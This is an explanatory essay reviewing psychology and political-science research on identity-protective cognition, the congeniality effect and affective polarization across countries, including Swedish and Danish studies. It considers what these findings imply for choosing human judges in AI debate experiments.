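# Identity-protective cognition outside the United States, and what it means for international judges of AI debates

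## What identity-protective cognition is and how experiments test for it

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to interpret evidence in a way that suits a group one belongs to. Someone whose family, friends and party all think gun control cuts crime has something to lose by deciding otherwise, and may read a study of it more or less carefully depending on its results. Researchers developed the idea mainly in the United States, with American participants, to explain why the public there stays divided on factual questions even when good evidence is easy to find.

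The idea now bears on a practical question in AI safety, which is whether it matters what country the judges of AI debates come from. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who usually knows less about the matter than the systems do, picks one. Researchers hope that a person who could not work out the answer alone can still recognize a bad argument once an opponent has pointed out the flaw. To test this, they use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and count how often the judge gets it right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it without hearing from an opponent. In both setups a person weighs evidence that is hard to check, and psychologists have looked for identity-protective cognition in much the same situation.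 If American judges lean one way on a question and Indian or Swedish judges lean another way, or do not lean at all, the country an experimenter recruits from could affect the result.

### Group loyalty and prior belief

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why a sensible person might process evidence like this. One voter's opinion about climate change alters neither the climate nor the policy, so being wrong about it does that voter almost no harm. Disagreeing with their own group can lose them trust, standing in the community and sometimes work. Once a factual position has become a sign of group membership, each person therefore does well to interpret the evidence as the group does, even though everybody is worse off when they all do so. Kahan and colleagues think the conditions for this are rare. Americans do not split into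 camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on questions of that kind the researchers expect people who are good at reasoning to reason well.

Identity-protective cognition is easy to confuse with ordinary reliance on prior belief, meaning whatever a person already thought about the question before seeing the evidence. Someone who has read twenty studies pointing one way is right to be suspicious of a twenty-first that points the other way. From the outside, that reader looks just like a loyal partisan, since both accept agreeable evidence quickly and look for flaws in the rest. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, explain that in identity-protective cognition people credit or dismiss facts to fit their group's position, while in confirmation bias they do it to fit what they already believed. The two usually go together,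 because group loyalty may have produced the earlier belief. They can be separated on a topic about which a person has an opinion and the group has none. For example, a man who thinks skin creams are useless, and reads a trial of one accordingly, is relying on a prior belief, because no party has a position on skin cream.

### The two-by-two table task

The experiment that most of this literature copies uses skin cream as its neutral topic. Participants read that rashes sometimes clear up or get worse on their own, and that medical researchers tested a new rash cream by giving it to one group of patients and not to another. After two weeks, the researchers counted how many people in each group had got better and how many had got worse. Participants see the four counts and have to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people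 who did not. The two right-hand columns below show the working, which participants have to do themselves.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Of the 298 treated patients, 223 improved (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 untreated patients (83.6%). The treated group's improvement rate was almost nine percentage points lower, although more than twice as many treated patients improved.

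Most people do not get that far, because two quicker comparisons both suggest that the cream works. The first compares the numbers in the top row, where 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, but it leaves out the untreated patients, most of whom also got better. The second compares the numbers in the first column, where 223 people improved with the cream and 107 without it, but it doesn't account for the treated group being much larger. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts fail. As Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a person who takes a shortcut therefore does worse than one who guesses. People can also make mistakes at several points in the correct method, which Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, break into three steps: seeing that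 the problem calls for proportions, dividing each count by the total for its row (not its column), and comparing the two groups' results.

Two changes turn this puzzle into a test of bias. The first is to swap the column headings, which reverses the right answer without changing the numbers. Now 223 users got worse and 75 got better, so 25.2% of users improved compared with 16.4% of non-users, and the cream helps although it looks harmful. The second is to change the topic from skin cream to gun control. In this version, the rows are cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that did not, and the columns count the cities where crime went down or up over the next year. Since the arithmetic is identical, a difference in accuracy between the gun and skin versions has to come from what people already think or feel about the topic.

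The key measure is the congeniality effect, which is how many percentage points more often people read the table correctly when the right answer suits their side than when it does not. If 50% of people read it correctly when the answer suits their side and 40% do when it does not, the effect is 10 points.

### The original result

Kahan and colleagues gave the task to 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. Each person saw one of four versions: the cream helps, the cream harms, the ban lowers crime, or the ban raises crime. They combined party and ideology into one scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican and used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average participant solved 3.7 of the problems.

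Across all four versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. In the skin cream version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants did equally well, and numeracy helped only at the top of the range. There, 48% of participants in the upper half of numeracy scores answered correctly, and accuracy reached 75% only in the top tenth. When the same numbers described gun control, accuracy in the top tenth was 57%.

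Politics accounted for much of the drop. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people one standard deviation to the left and to the right of the political average. Among those with low numeracy (three problems solved), partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among those with high numeracy (seven solved), the gap was 45 points. The paper became famous for finding that the gap was 20 points wider (plus or minus 16) among highly numerate people, who might have been expected to be harder to mislead about numbers.

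The proposed explanation is that people use their skill selectively. Readers who like the tempting wrong answer accept it, however numerate they are. Readers who dislike it look again, but only the numerate ones can then find the mistake. In the model, high numeracy raised a conservative Republican's chance of success by 21 points when the table showed that the ban increased crime, and a liberal Democrat's by 32 points when it showed a decrease. When the tables showed the unwelcome result, the gains were 3 and 11 points. Those last two figures have margins of error of 16 and 20 points, so the data are also compatible with numeracy helping a fair amount against one's own side. A sample of about a thousand, divided among four versions and then by politics and numeracy, is too small to estimate such an intricate pattern very precisely.

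Another result in the same data gets much less attention. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban increasing crime than when it showed a decrease. The researchers had not predicted this. They guessed that many participants, across the political spectrum, expected a ban to fail. If they were right, a belief largely unrelated to party affected people's answers about as much as party did among less numerate participants.

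### Three claims in one experiment

The study contains three claims, though people often cite it as a single finding, and any of them could be true without the others. The first is that a congeniality effect exists. The second is that the effect is larger among people who are better with numbers, which is what motivated numeracy means here. (Yu and Opfer also use the term for cases where the motivation comes from prior attitudes rather than politics.) The third is the identity claim, that loyalty to a group causes the effect and that it is more than a by-product of what people in the group already believe.

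The three have different consequences for choosing judges for AI debates. If there is only a congeniality effect, experimenters have reason to worry about which side judges are on. If there is motivated numeracy, recruiting cleverer judges would make the bias worse. And if prior beliefs explain most of the bias, experimenters would learn more by asking judges what they already think about the topic than by asking how they vote.

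### The American record since 2017

The most informative American retest is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Several teams had already failed to find motivated numeracy, and the original researchers had replied that small samples of convenient volunteers did not represent the American public well. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling from the national population, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people, about twice the original number. Each person saw the original four numbers attached to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

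The study found a congeniality effect. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). It did not find motivated numeracy, since more numerate people did better by practically the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (the slopes were 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. The congeniality effect was about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and about 2 points among those above it, although a reversal of that size could be chance.

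Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what people already believed about each topic. Agreement between the table and a person's prior belief had a 6-point effect, and adjusting for it reduced the effect of political side from 9.3 points to 8.1. This supports the identity claim, though how well such an adjustment can separate loyalty from belief is disputed.

The 9.3 points look small next to the original 25 and 45. I would not read much into the contrast, except that nobody should take 45 as the typical figure. → 

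The original figures are for people some way to the left or right of average who read about a single topic, while the later figure is an average across a whole sample and five topics.

Smaller American studies mostly agree. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's readings of the data in general but did not bias the numerate more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the highly numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. That is encouraging for debate, which is designed to show the judge competing interpretations. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, varied how hard the tables were and found that the congeniality effect depended on neither difficulty nor numerical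 skill. Gustafsson and colleagues reviewed the follow-up studies in 2025 and concluded that other researchers had mostly not reproduced the extra bias among the numerate.

The congeniality effect has also failed to appear. Maguire and colleagues tested 1,500 Americans in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election, with tables about lockdowns, face masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The parties were sharply divided on these topics, but Democrats and Republicans were equally good at reading the tables. Beliefs shared across the parties did affect how well people read the data. One table, which the researchers had meant to be politically neutral, compared how common a dry cough was in COVID-19 and in seasonal flu. 84% of participants answered correctly when the numbers showed that it was more common in COVID-19, but only 9% did when the numbers showed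 the opposite.

Yu and Opfer found something similar, on weaker evidence. They tested 1,000 American online workers in 2021 and saw no sign that numeracy enlarged the effect of political identity. In unplanned analyses, numeracy enlarged the effect of people's prior attitudes, but it did so for skin cream as well as guns, so protecting a political identity cannot explain it. Overall accuracy in their sample was no better than chance, and on the gun question people were right about equally often whether the data agreed with their attitudes (50%) or not (52%). The finding is therefore tentative and needs follow-up.

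Two newer American studies test the identity claim without using the table task. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, assigned people identities at random so that no group would start out knowing more than another. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a bogus personality test that put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and then judged statements such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants accepted statements that flattered their new team more readily than statements that flattered the other. So a group identity can bias judgment even when the groups don't differ in knowledge. However, accepting a one-line claim about Spain is very different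 from working through a table about gun control, and participants didn't risk losing friends over their assigned team.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people received information. Order should not affect the final opinion of someone who weighs evidence rationally. But if knowing a party's position distorts how people read the arguments, the party's endorsement should have a larger effect when people see it before the arguments than after. The researchers showed real state ballot measures to 1,500 Democrats and Republicans. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, and the effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. In a second study, also with 1,500 recruits, participants had to write an argument for or against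 a measure, with the side chosen at random. Being assigned to argue for the measure rather than against it raised support by 7 points if people learned their side after reading the information, and by nearly 12 points if they learned it before.

The ballot measures had supporters in both parties, so a person's position on them was a poor sign of party membership, and the theory of Kahan and colleagues would predict little bias on them. The contrast between the two studies is still somewhat relevant to AI debate, where a judge evaluates arguments made by AI systems.

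On the American evidence, the congeniality effect is real but depends on the topic, motivated numeracy is probably not a general feature of the public, and the identity claim is plausible but unsettled.

### What it would mean for these findings to generalize

A researcher who says that the American findings "generalize" to another country may mean only that people there also read congenial evidence more accurately than uncongenial evidence, however small the difference. This is the easiest standard to meet, and a study with a few hundred participants and one well-chosen topic is sometimes enough.

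A stricter meaning is that the effect is the same size. The 9.3-point effect that Stagnaro and colleagues found is the best American benchmark, since it comes from a representative sample and several topics. American results range from no effect on COVID-19 to 45 points among numerate partisans on guns, so a ten-point gap between two countries could easily reflect the choice of topic.

The effect may also appear abroad at a similar size but follow a different dividing line. American experimenters sort people into left and right and rarely need to think about it. Elsewhere, the main lasting division may be over religion, ethnicity, or attitudes to the nation and the outside world. An experimenter who recruits equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing judges for an AI debate assumes that the American division applies there too. In a country where people take sides by religion, that pool could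 look balanced even though nearly every judge leans the same way.

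## How party systems, partisan hostility and political divisions differ between countries

The American findings may apply better in countries whose politics more closely resemble America's. Political scientists often compare countries by affective polarization, which is warmth towards one's own political side combined with dislike of opposing sides. If people misread evidence out of loyalty to a party, they presumably do it more in countries where they feel more strongly about the parties.

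### Measuring hostility when there are many parties

American surveys measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives the Democrats 85 and the Republicans 20 has a gap of 65, and the average gap among partisans is the country's score. Surveys elsewhere more often ask how much people like each party on a scale from 0 to 10. Both questions are usually about parties, although researchers are interested in hostility between ordinary voters. *Affective polarization in Europe* (Wagner, 2024) reports that Dutch people's ratings of parties and of those parties' supporters correlate at 0.66, so party ratings are a fair but imperfect substitute for ratings of supporters.

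With more than two parties, it is no longer obvious which gap to measure. The distance between a voter's favorite and least favorite party is easy to calculate, but it treats someone who detests a fringe party the same as someone who detests the party that 40% of the country votes for. Wagner (2020), in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, therefore proposed weighting each party by its share of the vote. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, give the formula for one voter as

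spread = √ Σ v × (r − m)²

where r is the voter's rating of a party, v is that party's share of the vote, m is the voter's average rating (also weighted by vote share), and Σ means adding up over all parties. Here are three invented voters in an invented country with four parties.

| | Red (40% of the vote) | Green (10%) | Blue (40%) | Yellow (10%) | Best minus worst | Weighted spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
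| Anna | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |

Anna's weighted average rating is 7.2. She rates three parties 0.8 points above that average and Yellow 7.2 points below it. Squaring the distances and weighting them gives 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 51.84 = 5.76, and the square root of that is 2.4. Ben also dislikes only one party, but his score is much higher because that party is large. Carla has the highest score because she divides the parties into two equal camps, and her view of politics is the closest to an American partisan's.

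Wagner found that the choice between several such formulas made little difference to countries' scores. The choice of parties can matter more. Kasper and colleagues used Dutch ratings of 13 parties to compare a weighted score based on only four parties with the score based on all 13. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.92, depending on which four they used.

### Where the United States stands

On the usual measures, people in some Western democracies are more hostile to their political opponents than Americans are. People often assume that Americans are the most hostile, partly because most of the research is about them. *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (Gidron, Adams and Horne, 2020) used more than eighty election surveys from twenty Western democracies between 1996 and 2017. Among people who identified with a party, the United States was somewhat more polarized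 than average. Greece, Portugal and Spain were significantly more polarized than the United States, while Australia, Britain, France and New Zealand were at about the American level. The Netherlands and most of the Scandinavian countries were well below it.

Wagner's 2020 study of 51 countries ranked the United States even lower, below Sweden and most of the others. The two rankings seem to conflict on Sweden, but Gidron, Adams and Horne counted only people who identify with a party, while Wagner counted everyone. Americans who identify with a party are far more polarized than those who don't, and no other country in Wagner's data had as wide a gap between the two groups. A sample of committed Democrats and Republicans will therefore look much more hostile than the American public.

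An affective polarization score combines how much people like their own party with how much they dislike the others. Gidron, Adams and Horne found that American partisans tend to dislike other parties more, and like their own party less, than partisans elsewhere do.

The United States is more unusual for how fast partisan hostility has grown than for how high it is. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades. The average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other one in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020. The American trend, a rise of 5.6 points per decade, was the largest of the twelve, although the Swiss trend of 5.1 points was too uncertain to distinguish from it. Polarization rose more slowly in France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and trended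 downward in the other six countries, most clearly in Germany and Sweden.

These figures stop in 2017 and 2020, so a country where hostility was rising that fast could have moved up the ranking since. They also mostly cover rich countries. Neither Boxell and colleagues nor Gidron, Adams and Horne included India, Benin or Uganda. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, collected data from 35 survey programs and found no year with party ratings for all of Mexico, South Africa, Spain and the United States.

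### Many parties, but often two camps

European voters often group parties into blocs, according to Wagner's 2024 review, so a country can have fewer opposing sides than parties. A supporter of one left-wing party, for example, may feel warmly towards the whole left. Supporters of parties that have governed together also like each other more than their policy differences would suggest, even after the coalition has ended. Dislike often concentrates on the radical right, including among some people who feel no particular attachment to any party.

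In the United States, party, ideology, education and urban or rural residence largely align, so a researcher who knows someone's party can infer a good deal about the rest. Elsewhere, the strongest loyalties may have little to do with party. Britons formed identities around leaving or remaining in the European Union, Spaniards are divided over regional independence, and researchers in Sweden have studied a divide between people who identify with the nation and people who identify with the wider world.

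Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, tested which kinds of dispute make people more hostile. In June and July 2021 they surveyed 11,001 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. They randomly assigned each person to write about party disagreements on economic issues such as taxes and welfare, party disagreements on cultural issues such as immigration and national identity, or where they would like to go on vacation. Everyone then said how often they could trust supporters of opposing parties to do what was right for the country.

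Writing about either kind of dispute reduced trust, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, which the researchers put at about 0.12 points on a ten-point thermometer. They wanted to know whether such disputes cause distrust at all, and a few minutes of writing can't show the effect of years of political argument.

Immigration accounted for much of the cultural effect. In the cultural group, the 37% of people who mentioned it were significantly less trusting than similar people who had written about vacations. Among those who didn't mention it, the effect was close to zero. Only right-wing respondents who mentioned immigration showed this drop, and they tended to write about crime, illegal immigration and pressure on public services. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study because people chose whether to mention immigration. The researchers matched them to the comparison group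 on age, education, prior feelings about other parties and several other traits, but people who think of immigration unprompted may differ in unrecorded ways. Still, the pattern did not depend on any one country, which makes immigration a better topic than gun control for an experiment in several countries.

### Does hostility change how people treat evidence?

A country's thermometer score is useful here only if hostility affects how people handle information. The best direct evidence comes from Kim (2025), *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, which reports two experiments with American online workers on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. In the first, in 2016, 1,514 people read either an article about the law's effect on health costs or an unrelated text. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the position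 of the article they read, even when it went against their party, and their attitudes to the law ended up about 4 percentage points closer on average.

The second experiment, in 2018, had 4,506 participants. Before reading an article, some partisans wrote about what dissatisfied them in their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The articles came in a polite version and a version with the same facts plus insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Among people who had criticized their own party and then read a polite article, facts that favored the other side shifted attitudes by 6 percentage points, and facts that favored their own side shifted them by 4. Among people who had written against the other party, read the insults or both, facts that favored the other side still shifted attitudes, but by only 3 points, while facts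 that favored their own side shifted them by 7.

Kim assigned the conditions at random, so people in the hostile and friendly groups had on average the same knowledge and values beforehand. Prior belief alone therefore cannot explain why they reacted differently, which supports the identity claim. The insults complicate this a little, since readers of any party may reasonably doubt an author who resorts to abuse. But the writing task had an effect even without insults. After reading a polite article in favor of the law, Republicans who had criticized their own party moved by 6 points, while those who had written about disliking Democrats did not move.

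Kim measured changes of opinion about one law and did not test whether people could correctly interpret a table of numbers. The experiment also varied hostility among Americans, so it is only suggestive evidence about countries where people are less hostile to begin with.

An experiment in nine democracies is a reason to be careful about that step. In 2022, researchers surveyed about 18,000 people in Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They told a third of them that supporters of their favorite and least favorite parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. According to the University of Bergen, where two of the researchers work, the exercise warmed feelings towards opponents by 3 to 10 points out of 100, made people less willing to discriminate against them, and strengthened support for democratic principles,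 except in the United States, where it had no effect.

The United States stands out less clearly in the results for individual countries. The exercise did not warm feelings in France, Spain or Brazil. American feelings warmed by about 3 points, though a change of that size could be chance. Americans did not improve in how they said they would treat opponents or in their support for democratic rules. Italians also became warmer without the expected benefits, and some of their attitudes got worse. The clearest benefits were in Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden. The same change in feeling can thus have different consequences in different countries, and a thermometer score may be a poor guide to how people will treat evidence.

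### What each explanation predicts abroad

There are three main candidates for the cause of the congeniality effect, and each leads to a different expectation about other countries.

If the cause is loyalty to a party, the effect should be smaller where party loyalties are weaker. Based on Gidron, Adams and Horne's ranking, partisans in the Netherlands and most of Scandinavia should show a smaller effect than American partisans, those in Britain and Australia about the same, and those in Greece, Portugal and Spain a larger one. Within a country, strong partisans should show a larger effect than people who only lean towards a party. The prediction also depends on who is in the sample. Sweden is above the United States in Wagner's ranking of whole electorates, so a study of the general public might find a larger effect in Sweden than in the United States, whereas a study of partisans would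 find a smaller one.

Parties may be only one kind of group that can have this influence. If any identity that people care about can have it, the effect should persist in countries with weak parties and follow whichever lasting division matters most there. Where that division is not between left and right, an experimenter who sorted people into left and right would underestimate the bias or miss it completely. After a null result, someone can always say that the researchers measured the wrong identity, so a study can only really test this prediction if it names the division in advance.

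Finally, prior beliefs could produce the effect without group loyalty. If so, the effect should follow people's attitudes on the issue, whatever the party system, and two members of the same party who disagree about the issue should make opposite mistakes. It should also appear on topics where no group has a position, as it did with the dry cough table that Maguire and colleagues used.

Group loyalty and prior belief usually go together, so the most informative participants are those who disagree with their own side. For a Swedish Social Democrat who believes that immigration raises crime, prior belief favors one reading of a crime table, and party loyalty may favor the other.

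## Sweden and Denmark: evidence from multiparty systems

Sweden and Denmark are good places to test whether the congeniality effect depends on American-style partisanship. Both countries have many parties, and partisans there are mostly less hostile to other parties than Democrats and Republicans are to each other.

### Refugees and crime in Sweden

In December 2016, Thérese Lind and three colleagues at Linköping University gave the table task to 1,015 Swedish adults, who matched the population in age and gender but were better educated. The political topic was whether taking in refugees raises crime. Many refugees, most of them from Syria, had arrived in the preceding years, and Swedes disagreed sharply about how many more to accept.

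Each participant read one table about refugees and one about the skin cream. The refugee table showed how many Norwegian communities had seen crime go up or down, split by whether they had received refugees. The data were fictitious. Lind and colleagues chose Norway so that people would use the table and not what they thought they knew about Sweden. Some participants saw a table in which crime had risen in the communities with refugees compared with those without, and others saw one in which it had fallen.

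The researchers sorted people mainly by worldview, asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale between "world citizen" and "Swede". They described world citizens as people who believe that everyone should have equal rights and that we share a responsibility to help others whatever their nationality. They described Swedes as people who believe that Swedish citizens should have some privileges and that Swedes have a greater responsibility to help one another than to help foreigners. About 40% leaned towards world citizen (the globally oriented) and 38% towards Swede (the nationally oriented). The main analysis left out the rest, who chose the midpoint.

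| | Correct when the table showed more crime | Correct when the table showed less crime | Congeniality effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationally oriented | 69.3% | 42.1% | 27.2 points |
| Globally oriented | 50.5% | 62.1% | 11.6 points |

The two congeniality effects average about 19 points. In each version of the skin cream problem, the groups differed by about 7 points, which could easily be chance.

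The data don't show that the nationally oriented were more than twice as biased, although the last column makes it look that way. Across both groups, people did about 8 points better when the table showed more crime. If everyone, whatever their worldview, was somewhat inclined to answer "more crime", that would add 8 points to the nationally oriented group's effect and subtract 8 from the other group's. Correcting for it leaves both groups at about 19. Kahan and colleagues' American participants had a similar shared inclination, in their case to expect a gun ban to fail.

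People with firm views produced most of the effect. Accuracy differed by 31 points between people at opposite ends of the scale (the two outermost positions on each side) when the table showed more crime, and by 34 when it showed less. It did not differ significantly between people one step either side of the middle.

The Swedish figure of 19 points is about twice the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues measured in the United States. It comes from a single divisive topic and excludes the undecided, so it doesn't show that Swedes are more biased than Americans. But Swedes evidently made this kind of mistake even though hostility between their partisans is relatively mild.

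It is less clear that people were protecting an identity. The worldview question is almost a question about refugee policy. A person who thinks Swedes should help Swedes first probably already opposes taking in more refugees, and may sincerely expect them to raise crime. The effect could therefore come from group loyalty, a prior belief, or both.

### Why left and right gave a weaker pattern

Lind and colleagues also asked people where they stood between left and right and how they would vote. The researchers expected worldview to be a better predictor, because Swedish opinion on refugees had not divided clearly along the traditional lines. For example, more than 85% of voters for the right-wing Moderate Party placed themselves on the right, but only 51% were nationally oriented.

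When the researchers repeated the analysis using left and right, they found the same pattern in a weaker form. Linköping University (2019) reports that party affiliation also mattered. The traditional division was therefore relevant, but it was a poor substitute for the one people were using on this topic.

The correlation between worldview and left–right position was 0.40, where 1 would mean that each predicts the other perfectly. Sorting people into left and right therefore misclassifies many of them by worldview. A nationally oriented Social Democrat counts as left and a globally oriented Moderate counts as right, and their mistakes partly cancel out those of people whose worldview is typical of their side. If worldview caused the whole effect, and left–right position mattered only through its link with worldview, the 19-point effect would shrink to roughly 8 points (0.40 × 19). An experimenter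 who asked Swedes only the American question might have found them about as biased as Americans, and would have missed more than half of the bias.

Moderate Party voters could also help to separate party loyalty from worldview, since they differ in worldview. But only about half of Lind and colleagues' participants saw each refugee table, so a convincing comparison within one party would need a much larger sample.

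### Numeracy, and a second Swedish topic

Lind and colleagues tested motivated numeracy against the opposite prediction, that numerate people would be less biased. This could happen if people answer from a quick feeling about whether a result is good or bad, and numerate people are better at noticing and overruling that feeling.

Participants answered six numeracy questions and got 2.3 right on average. More numerate people generally read the tables better, including when the result was unwelcome. When the table showed more crime, each additional correct numeracy answer narrowed the nationally oriented group's advantage by about 4.3 points. A result that strong would turn up about 7% of the time if numeracy had no effect on that advantage. When the table showed less crime, numeracy had no detectable effect on the gap between the groups. The evidence against motivated numeracy became clearer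 when the researchers used the full worldview scale instead of two groups. Lind told Linköping University that the results pointed to an intuitive process, which is a strong conclusion to draw from them.

Strömbäck and colleagues (2021) examined the question again and added a second political topic. Their sample of 1,211 included 1,008 adults from the Swedish public, tested in March 2019, and 203 Linköping students from a pilot. Everyone read three tables, one on refugees and crime, one on gender quotas and company performance, and one on two skin lotions. The researchers sorted people by worldview for the refugee table, and for the quota table they asked whether it was more important to give everyone equal career opportunities or to let companies recruit whoever they liked.

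The researchers registered these pairings and their predictions before the main data collection, and the predictions held on both topics. When the table showed that crime had fallen in the communities with refugees, nationally oriented people were 14 percentage points less likely than globally oriented people to read it correctly. When it showed that companies with quotas had done worse, people who put equality first were 13 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than people who put free choice first.

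Each side did worse on the topic where the result was unwelcome to it. Strömbäck and colleagues showed only one version of each table, so these are gaps between groups, not congeniality effects. Such a gap could arise because one group is worse at reading tables, but the groups did equally well on the lotion table. The corresponding gap in Lind and colleagues' study, for the table showing less crime, was 20 points. Part of the difference may come from the new worldview scale, which had six points and no midpoint, so even people with no real leaning had to choose a side.

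Among more numerate people, the gap between the nationally and globally oriented was smaller on refugees, but the gap between the two sides on quotas was larger, as motivated numeracy predicts. The same people answered both questions, so differences between countries or in how the researchers measured numeracy cannot explain the contrast. If the researchers had tested one topic in Sweden and the other in the United States, someone would probably have attributed it to culture.

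Both numeracy results are shakier than this summary suggests. The quota result comes from a statistical model that uses all six points of the scale, but in a plain comparison of the two groups, the gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. The refugee result is weaker support for Lind and colleagues' finding than it seems, because their finding came from the table showing more crime, and Strömbäck and colleagues used only a table showing less. Gustafsson and colleagues count the study as a possible exception to the general failure to reproduce motivated numeracy.

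Strömbäck and colleagues also tested whether quick feelings cause the bias. They gave some participants 45 seconds per table and the rest as long as they wanted. The median response took 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without it. If quick feelings were responsible, the time limit should have increased the bias, since people had less time to correct themselves. The hurried participants were less accurate on both political tables but no more biased. If anything, the gaps between the sides were slightly smaller.

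Kiil, a Danish researcher, tested another explanation, that voters reject opposing facts to avoid bad feelings. According to PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts*, Kiil surveyed more than 4,100 Danish voters about factual claims on immigration, half attributed to left-wing politicians and half to right-wing ones, and concluded that voters do not reject facts for this reason.

### Making the table easier to read

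If people fall back on their side's answer because the arithmetic is hard, doing some of it for them should reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in two experiments. They work in Sweden but recruited UK residents online (974 and 1,004 people, none of them Muslim), so their results are about Britain.

The table concerned whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. The researchers sorted participants with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for traditional morality, obedience to authority and harsh treatment of rule-breakers. They compared people at least one standard deviation above the average with people at least one below it, which left about a third of each sample. The pattern was broadly similar when they sorted participants by left and right, or by Labour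 and Conservative.

Participants saw the same table twice. In one experiment, the second showing came with a short text that worked through the whole calculation, including the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias fell only slightly. The researchers suspect that many people skipped the text because they had nothing to gain from a right answer.

In the other experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table next to the counts, so readers only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy across both topics rose from 51% to 72%, and much of the bias on the prayer room table disappeared.

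| | Correct when the result was welcome | Correct when it was unwelcome | Congeniality effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High authoritarianism, counts only | 64.1% | 31.1% | 33.0 points |
| High authoritarianism, with percentages | 64.1% | 62.2% | 1.9 points |
| Low authoritarianism, counts only | 65.8% | 46.9% | 18.9 points |
| Low authoritarianism, with percentages | 86.8% | 73.5% | 13.3 points |

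Averaged over the two groups, the congeniality effect fell from 26 points to about 8. Almost all of the remaining effect was among less authoritarian participants. These figures are rough, because each percentage comes from only about 40 people and each effect has a margin of error of around 20 points.

The experiment also had no control group that saw the plain table twice, and people may do better on a second attempt anyway. But practice alone does not explain the highly authoritarian group's performance very well, because it should also have helped them with welcome results, and there they did no better than before.

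In these experiments, a correct prose explanation that included the percentages did little to reduce the bias. AI debaters also explain things in prose, and they might do better to give the judge two numbers to compare. Judges who earn more for correct answers may read more carefully than these participants did, so prose explanations could reduce bias more in debate than they did here.

Neither experiment supported motivated numeracy. In the prose experiment, the most numerate participants got 88.5% right on the skin cream question and 68.3% on the prayer room question, while the least numerate did about equally badly on both. The political topic made the most numerate participants less accurate, but not more one-sided than the others.

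One result from the prose experiment should make researchers cautious about the method. Highly authoritarian participants read the skin cream table correctly 68% of the time when it showed that the cream helped, but only 36% of the time when it showed that the cream harmed. That gap is about as large as the gaps on political topics, even though nobody has a side to defend on skin cream. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that a cream that makes rashes worse may seem implausible. The gap did not recur in their other experiment, and it may have been chance because each group had so few people.

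### Public and private hospitals in Denmark

Danish researchers have mostly studied whether people who favor public services can correctly read figures that favor private ones. Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2016) showed Danes performance figures for public and private hospitals and schools. Participants tended to think their preferred kind of provider performed better, whatever the figures showed. When the researchers removed the words "public" and "private", the bias disappeared.

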